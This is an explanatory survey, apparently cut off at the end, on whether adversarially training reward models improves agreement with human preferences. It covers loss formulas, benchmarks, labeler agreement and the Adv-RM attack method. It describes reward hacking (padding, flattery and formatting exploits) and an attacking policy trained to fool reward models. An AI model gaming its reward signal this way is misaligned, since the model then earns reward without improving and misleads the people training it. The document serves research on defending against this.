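# Whether adversarially trained reward models agree better with human preferences

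## How reward models are trained, fooled and compared with human judgments

A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use the scores to choose among responses that a policy has already written.

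A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and makes mistakes on text unlike the examples people judged. A policy in training produces many responses and shifts towards those that score well, so it tends to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. One remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers collect bad responses that the reward model scores highly, or make small changes to text that mislead it, and then train it to score these cases correctly. This doesn't necessarily make the reward model agree better with people in general, and whether it does depends a good deal on how researchers define agreement in a given experiment.

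### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how reward models are usually trained. Labelers read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair. Developers copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until its scores predict the labelers' choices.

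The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response people chose, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

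If a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if they did prefer it and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if they preferred the other response.

Training lowers the average loss, and each pair pushes on its own gap with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the right choice. In this example, the force is 0.31 if the model had the order right and 0.69 if it had the order wrong. Pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. A pair with a gap of 4 in the wrong direction has a loss of 4.02 and a push of 0.98, so a small batch of adversarial pairs can have an effect out of proportion to its size.

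Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and researchers have to rescale two reward models before comparing their scores. (Some developers fit the model to numerical ratings with a squared-error loss instead; *reWordBench* (2025), by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, sets out both versions.)

### How a policy uses the scores

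Once the reward model is fixed, developers train the policy to write responses that score well, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). They also charge the policy for drifting from its starting point. In the form that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use, the policy $\pi$ maximizes the average over prompts of

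$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one divides the probability that the policy now gives each response it writes by the probability that the starting model gave that response, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses $0.05 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty is used because the reward model's scores are most reliable on text like its training data.

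In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy isn't trained, but selection still shifts the output away from what the policy would normally produce, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula. In its experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in quality, so KL is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing the two.

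### Reward hacking, surface features and adversarial responses

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward in ways that do not improve its responses, or that make them worse. A standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes. Language models usually hack rewards in more ordinary ways. Gao and colleagues, for example, mention policies that wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the score rises while true quality falls. The survey lists padding, flattery and exploits of formatting among the common kinds.

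A surface feature is a property such as length, formatting or tone that can move the score without making the response better. If a correct answer gains points when its author repeats it in other words, the reward model is responding to length. Gao and colleagues explain how this can come about. Suppose longer answers are always better ones in the training data. The reward model then learns that longer is better, and goes on scoring by that rule at lengths where it no longer holds. (Within the ordinary range length may still be a fair clue to quality, so relying on it is not always a mistake.)

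An adversarial response is one that the reward model scores highly although people would judge it worse than the alternative. In one example from *reWordBench*, the prompt is a request for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the correct response is "Dolphin and shark". The other response is a fluent sentence that wrongly lists three animals: sharks, whales and dolphins. It would be an adversarial response if a reward model scored it higher. Leading reward models have made stranger errors, such as giving high scores to responses with random text in the middle, according to Bukharin and colleagues.

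The definition combines a score and a human judgment. Human judgments are much more expensive to obtain than scores, which cost almost nothing, and this difference has shaped the research from the start.

### The proposal of 2016

The idea of training against such responses goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper describes a learning system as in effect an adversary of its reward function, because the system searches for any way to get a high reward while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. It suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly and a human rates low. The paper compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and adds that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense it leaves open, than the agent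 it checks. It separately lists adversarial training as a way to make learned reward functions resist misleading inputs. OpenAI's blog post *faulty reward functions* similarly warns that adversarial examples could leave a learned reward function with "unnatural" regions of high reward.

Amodei and colleagues did not build any of this. Bukharin and colleagues, who built a version nine years later, point out that relying on human annotators as the proposal describes would be expensive and difficult. Their own method uses no new human labels and instead assumes that an ordinary response from the starting policy is better than the adversarial one. Such substitutions save money, but they also let a reward model improve by the experiment's own measure without anyone collecting human judgments.

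### Test sets that record human choices

Held-out agreement is the share of response pairs not used in training that the reward model ranks the same way human judges did. Random guessing gives 50%. The oldest benchmarks for it are the test splits of datasets that developers collected for RLHF. Lambert and colleagues gather several of these, including 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful data, 9,000 from OpenAI's work on summarization and 1,741 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They warn that disagreement among the labelers caps accuracy on such data at between 60% and 70%. That cap looks more like a rule of thumb than a hard limit, since the best reward models on their own leaderboard averaged about 75% over these three sets and a small fourth one.

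A larger and more recent collection comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The votes come from 6,120 people, the responses from 20 models and the prompts from more than 121 languages. Accuracy leaves out the votes that ended in a tie. (PPE also has a second part, in which programs check whether answers are correct. That part does not measure preference.)

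Scores on the PPE votes are low and close together. The best reward model reached 66.56%. A rule that always picks the longer response reached 59.81%, beating several well-known reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 56.62%, which Bukharin and colleagues count among the top performers on RewardBench. The length rule scored only 6.10% on pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, so breaking scores down by length reveals much more about a reward model than the overall score does.

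Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the human preference pairs predicts the popularity of policies trained with it. They used each of nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter policy, then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes. This accuracy predicted the policies' popularity better than any other measure they tried. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with popularity. Nine models is a small sample, and the policies learned from fixed pairs rather than by PPO, which is more likely to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

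### Substitutes for human choices

RewardBench consists of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is better for a verifiable reason. The reasoning pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions in mathematics with wrong ones. Many safety pairs contrast a refusal with harmful text. In the easiest chat pairs, the chosen response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. People checked the pairs, but the researchers determined the right answer by how they built each pair, not by a vote.

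The way a benchmark is built can introduce unintended differences between correct and incorrect responses. Wu and colleagues noticed that in every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect response puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could score well on these pairs using only the format. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case.

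RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced as a harder successor, has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one right response and three wrong ones, so that guessing gives 25%. The source of the labels varies by domain:

- For factuality (475 prompts), two language models have to agree on whether a response is accurate.
- For precise instructions (160), such as writing without the letter u, a program checks the constraint.
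- For mathematics (183), the label starts as a majority vote over sampled answers, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
- For safety (450), GPT-4o applies written rubrics and people verify the results.
- For focus (495), the wrong responses are wrong by design, because a model wrote them for a slightly altered prompt.
- For ties (102), the researchers wrote questions with several equally good answers, and a reward model should score all of these above every wrong answer.

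Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. It predicted PPO results much less well. In 17 training runs, Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and that some of the top scorers produced poor ones when they derived from a different base model than the policy.

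A gold reward model is another kind of substitute for human judgments. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy is optimized harder against a reward model, but human labels for this would have cost too much. They instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the smaller models and measured the policies' gold scores.

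The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty above. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models and more training pairs delayed or reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the small models barely beat chance.

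Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Because of the logarithm, more data helps only slowly. When $K$ is large enough not to limit the gain, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 11%.

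Much of the work on adversarial training uses a gold reward model because it gives exact and unlimited labels. But the gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors. They also acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a small model with the same bias will still agree with it.

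LLM judges are general-purpose language models that researchers ask which of two responses is better. They stand in for human raters most often when researchers compare finished policies. On the PPE votes, the best ensemble of judges agreed with the crowd 68.59% of the time, two percentage points above the best reward model, so such judges match human votes about as well as good reward models do. Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a GPT-4 judge choosing between "better", "same" and "worse" agreed with a group of experts 64% of the time, but with annotators from the general public only 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that a reward signal built on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots.

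### How often people agree with one another

Human labels are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of summary comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another about as often. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar rate of 72.6% among labelers who had passed a screening test and rated responses to general instructions.

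Disagreement between labelers limits the accuracy a reward model can score on a test set. If each pair has one truly better response and each labeler independently picks it with probability $q$, two labelers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 73% then implies that $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would score about 84% against single labels. Disagreement also shrinks measured improvements. Measured accuracy equals $(1-q)+(2q-1)a$, where $a$ is true accuracy, so a real gain of 3 points shows up as about 2.

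However, a comparison may not have one true answer. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators split on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.268 there and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, another common training set. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, which no reward model with a single score can satisfy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many labels express no stable preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

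### How large a difference has to be

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For example, Bukharin and colleagues report that one attack succeeded on 8.31% of 128 prompts. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.0831\times 0.9169/128}$, or 2.44 percentage points, which matches their published figure. The true value lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, though this approximation is poor near 0% and 100%. The table applies the formula to the main test sets, assuming that the model is right 70% of the time and that every item has equal weight.

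| Test set | Items | What decides the right answer | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | 16,038, less ties | Votes by website visitors | at least 0.4 points |
| OpenAI summarization | 9,000 | Human labelers | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic Helpful | 6,192 | Human labelers | 0.6 points |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1,741 | Human preferences | 1.1 points |
| RewardBench, all pairs | 2,985 | Construction, with human checks | 0.8 points |
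| RewardBench, Chat Hard section | 456 | Construction, with human checks | 2.1 points |
| RewardBench 2, all domains | 1,865 | Varies by domain | 1.1 points |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | A program | 3.6 points |
| Gold model test split of 2022 | 10,000 | Another reward model | 0.5 points |

When two models are tested on separate sets of equal size, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.4 times that of a single model's accuracy. If both models take the same test of $n$ pairs, the difference depends only on the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of such pairs, divided by $n$. For example, if there are 100 such pairs in a test of 1,000 and the new model is right on 60 of them, it gains 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point. The formula for separate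 test sets would give a standard error of 2 points. Papers seldom report the number of such pairs, so readers often have only this cruder estimate. Neither estimate covers the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Three possible results

Adversarial training can change a reward model in three ways that matter here, and one experiment may show more than one of them.

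- **Better agreement.** The reward model orders more held-out pairs as people did, by a margin that exceeds the sampling error. Only test sets with human choices show this directly.
- **Less use of surface features.** The score moves less when length, format or wording changes and the content stays the same. Overall agreement may rise, fall or stay where it was.
- **Repair of the found failures only.** The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that make the reward model misorder a pair or raise a score it should not raise, drops for the kind of attack used in training. Other kinds work as well as before, so there is no transfer, and agreement on ordinary pairs does not move.

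## Why training against failures could raise, lower or leave agreement unchanged

A reward model that stops making a particular mistake will agree better with people if the mistake appears in the test pairs and correcting it doesn't make the model's other judgments worse, but either condition can fail.

### How common adversarial pairs are in the test set

Call a pair adversarial if it contains an adversarial response, and ordinary if it doesn't. When a share $w$ of the test pairs is adversarial, held-out agreement is a weighted average,

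$$A = (1-w)\,a_{\text{ord}} + w\,a_{\text{adv}},$$

where $a_{\text{ord}}$ and $a_{\text{adv}}$ are the reward model's accuracies on ordinary and adversarial pairs. Suppose adversarial training raises $a_{\text{adv}}$ from 5% to 95% and leaves $a_{\text{ord}}$ alone, so that $A$ rises by $90w$ points. If 0.5% of the test pairs are adversarial, the gain is 0.45 points. In a test of 2,000 pairs, that means nine more correct answers out of ten adversarial pairs, and the standard error of the model's accuracy is about one point. If half of the pairs are adversarial, the gain is 45 points.

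A test set of ordinary responses can miss nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose that one in 400 of a policy's responses is adversarial and that the reward model scores these responses above all others. A random pair of responses will include an adversarial one about 0.5% of the time. But best-of-n selection picks an adversarial response whenever there is one among the n, which happens 4% of the time with 16 responses and half the time with 277. Reinforcement learning can also make adversarial responses more common, because the policy learns to write them.

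By the same formula, if adversarial training lowers agreement by 1 point on ordinary pairs and raises it by 90 points on adversarial ones, overall agreement rises only when more than 1.1% of the pairs are adversarial.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured a tradeoff of this kind, though with responses that were not adversarial. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs. In some pairs, the responses came from the policy they were about to train, and the responses in the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A gold reward model labeled all the pairs.

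| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs gained 7.3 points on the policy's responses and lost 13.2 on the others, so it raises the overall score only if the policy's responses make up more than 64% of the test. Replacing half gained 5.3 points and lost 0.4, so it raises the overall score if they make up more than 7%. If adversarial pairs behave similarly, mixing them with ordinary data should lose far fewer points on other responses than training on them alone.

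### Surface features that predict real preferences

Adversarial training may also lower accuracy on ordinary pairs by stopping the reward model from using a feature, such as length, that helps predict preferences there. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of ordinary pairs, which is close to the result for Chatbot Arena votes. In half of the pairs, the reward model can judge the content and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, it can't tell from the content which response people prefer. If it picks the longer response in that half, it scores $0.5\times 80 + 0.5\times 60 = 70\%$ overall. If it ignores length, it has to guess in that half and scores 65% overall.

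If someone pads the worse response in every pair, the model that falls back on length gets the whole unclear half wrong and scores 40%, while the model that ignores length still scores 65%. Training a model not to rely on length therefore gains 25 points on padded pairs and loses 5 on ordinary ones, so overall agreement rises only if more than one pair in six is padded.

One study provides some evidence that length helps on real data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave a reward model the response length as a separate input, and its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 72% to 75%. The gain is surprisingly large, because the chosen responses in that dataset average only 16 characters more than the rejected ones (956 against 940). Length may have helped mainly in combination with the text, and the extra input might also have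 made training easier in some way that has little to do with length.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers met this trade-off earlier in image classification. An adversarial example there is an image altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. In adversarial training, researchers look for the most damaging small change to each training image and train the classifier on the altered image. These classifiers withstand more attacks but usually get fewer ordinary images right.

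*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case in which this loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ further features is a normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, so one alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it very well. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary that can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average's mean to $-0.03y$, and the sign then matches the label only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

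No classifier can do very well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. An attacked input of class +1 whose first feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input of class −1 whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Attacked inputs whose first feature is correct make up 95% of the attacked total, and ordinary inputs whose first feature is wrong make up 5% of the ordinary total. Each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs therefore allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy cannot exceed 19% under attack, and one with 96% cannot exceed 76%.

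Real images seem to contain such fragile features too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)] > 0$. A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful.

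To measure how much fragile features contribute, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled images correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where each class always received the same wrong label and the visible content therefore pointed consistently to a wrong answer. The fragile patterns must therefore carry real information about the class, which a classifier loses if it stops using them.

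Tsipras and colleagues also plotted how strongly each pixel affected the classifier's loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary classifiers, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other features that people notice. The evidence is a set of pictures, and the researchers call the experiments exploratory. Still, the result separates two possible meanings of "agreeing with people", because the adversarially trained classifiers relied on features closer to the ones people use but gave the correct label less often.

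The amount of data also matters. In the same paper, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it with the full set. Preference datasets are small compared with the variety of text that a reward model has to score, so adversarial training could raise a reward model's accuracy too.

### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

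Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.21 apart, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the distance was at least three times the size of the usual attack in all four datasets they examined. If the classes are this far apart, a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class is right on every image, and it stays right under attack because the attack moves an image by less than half the gap. This argument does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes are not separated because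 the first feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of the other features overlap.

This proves only that a good classifier exists, and training may not find it. When Yang and colleagues used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, recovered less than 2 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits did not fall.

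Two other replies concern the theory. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), by Stutz and colleagues, objects that the adversary in the constructed example does not produce proper adversarial examples as the paper defines them. The objection has some force because the attack replaces most of the features with values typical of the other class, so the right answer has arguably changed as well. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and only adversarial training finds it.

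In practice the loss has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only two robust models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the losses were still 4 to 14 points when Bunzel kept only exact matches. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

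It isn't clear how much of this applies to reward models. The reply from Yang and colleagues probably carries over badly, because it depends on classes that do not overlap. Labelers agree with one another on only about three-quarters of comparisons, so two nearly identical pairs can easily have opposite labels. But the large losses in accuracy may not carry over either. Adversarial training on images penalizes the classifier for reacting to any small change in the pixels, which removes many useful features at once, whereas reward model researchers usually target particular failures. Training a reward model to give lower scores to answers with random text in the middle should barely reduce agreement on ordinary pairs, since no one prefers such text. Training it to disregard length or a confident tone could reduce agreement much more.

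### Responses that are bad only by assumption

Many methods, including that of Bukharin and colleagues, assume that the adversarial response is the worse one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) make small edits to a response, such as swapping characters, deleting words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and assume that the edited version should never score higher than the original. Inserting an unrelated sentence nearly always makes a response worse. Deleting a word usually does too, but it can also remove an error, and training then teaches the reward model not to score the better response higher.

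Searching for high-scoring responses makes wrong labels more common, because a high score from a decent reward model is evidence that a response is good. Suppose a method generates 1,000 responses and labels them all as worse than the alternative, but 50 are better. A reward model that is right 80% of the time will score 40 of these 50 above the alternative, along with 190 of the 950 worse ones. The method keeps these 230 as adversarial responses, and 17% of their labels are wrong, up from 5% in the original 1,000. With a reward model that is right 95% of the time, half of the labels would be wrong. The share of wrong labels therefore grows as reward models improve, unless the method generates responses that are almost certain to be bad.

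Wrong labels also inflate the reported gain. Before training, the reward model in this example scores all 230 responses above their alternatives, so its accuracy against the assumed labels is 0%. If training succeeds completely, that accuracy rises to 100%. Measured against human judgment, accuracy on these pairs rises from 17% to 83%, a gain of 65 points. The 40 wrongly labelled pairs have trained the model to mark down something that people like, and it may do the same on ordinary pairs.

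The harm from a wrong label depends partly on the loss. Tamber and colleagues use a penalty of the form $\max(0,\, r(x,y')-r(x,y))^2$, where $y'$ is the edited version of response $y$. The penalty is zero once the edited version no longer scores higher, so a wrong label pushes the two scores together only until they are equal. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the original's score above the edited version's, with a gradient that shrinks as the gap grows.

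### Accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the policy

Even with a reliable measurement of held-out agreement, developers may not be able to tell which reward model will produce the better policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the copy and measured its gain in gold score as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

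Accuracy had a moderate rank correlation with this fraction, 0.75 under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. The setting also favored a strong correlation, because reversing labels at random spreads the errors fairly evenly. Adversarial training changes the errors in one small region, where there may be few ordinary pairs.

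Wen and colleagues also analyzed the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. In that case, an extra point of score brings an average of $\rho^2 = \sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ points of true quality. They solved for accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. A reward model with 75% accuracy has $\rho^2 = 0.5$, so an extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. At 80% accuracy, it brings 0.65 points.

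In this idealized case, accuracy is all one needs to know about a reward model, and more optimization never makes the policy worse on average. The simulations did not always fit this case. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another it fell for nearly all the copies, even though the accuracies were similar. The noise in the second case can't have been both normally distributed and independent of the true quality. A few responses with very large errors would produce this drop, since they barely affect accuracy but strongly influence what a policy learns to produce. Adversarial training tries to correct these errors. Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues (2024) that states the general point in its subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where regret is the quality a policy loses because it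 was optimized for an imperfect reward.

Razin and colleagues give a different reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. If a policy writes two responses equally often and they score 0.5 and −0.5, the variance is 0.25. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 keep the same order but reduce the variance to 0.0001, which makes the minimum time about 14 times longer.

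They also tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. They compressed the gold scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and very little variance. Policies trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ordered only about 60% to 65% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, which was one of only a few in the comparison. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where policies trained on inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. In best-of-n selection, only the order matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

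Adversarial training might therefore improve policies without improving agreement. In one comparison by Tamber and colleagues, a reward model with strong adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs than the standard model, yet an LLM judge preferred the policy trained with it. Policies trained with such reward models also drifted less from their starting point. Low reward variance could also reduce drift by slowing training. Tamber and colleagues rescaled all the rewards to a common mean and spread beforehand, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but the scores for responses to a single prompt can still be close together.

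## Adv-RM: training against responses found by an attacking model

In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology published Adv-RM, a method that finds adversarial responses automatically. They train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. They then add some of these responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The reward model's RewardBench score rose by only 0.7 points, and they did not measure how well the new model agrees with people.

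### The attacking policy

Adv-RM needs two reward models. One is the target, $R_1$, which the researchers want to attack. The other is a comparison model, $R_2$, which helps to show whether a response is really bad. The researchers rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

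$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt $x$. A response above the threshold earns the target's score minus $\lambda$ times the comparison model's score. A response below it earns the target's score minus a large constant $C$, which is meant to make missing the threshold the worst outcome. (The paper's appendix gives $C$ as −25, but the formula subtracts $C$, so the intended value is presumably 25.)

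Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A good answer that scores 3 on the target model and 2 on the comparison model gets a reward of $3-20=-17$. A response that scores 1 and −2 gets $1+20=21$. A response that scores −0.5 on the target model gets −25.5, whatever it scores on the comparison model.

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. At these values, the attacker gains about as much from lowering the comparison model's score by one point as from raising the target's score by ten. It therefore gains relatively little by seeking the target's highest scores, and mostly learns to write responses to which the comparison model gives very low scores but the target still gives above-average ones.

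An earlier version of the objective maximized only the disagreement between the two models, but their scores can differ even when both are high. In a simulated test, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts under a strict criterion, compared with 16% when the two models had equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

The attacker writes many responses during its training, and the researchers keep those that meet two conditions. The target must score the response above $T(x)$, and the weighted difference $R_1-\lambda R_2$ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. For example, if the two models' scores correlate at 0.7 on ordinary responses and $\lambda$ is 10, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of 9.3. A response that scores 0.5 on the target then passes only if the comparison model scores it below about −1.8. Without this filter,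 the success rate in the same simulated test was 73%.

Each response that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair, on the assumption that a response with this pattern of scores is bad. The preferred half is an ordinary response from the starting policy. The target scores it above average but below the adversarial response. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human-labelled data and train a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They then attack the new model and repeat the process.

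### Disagreement as a sign of low quality

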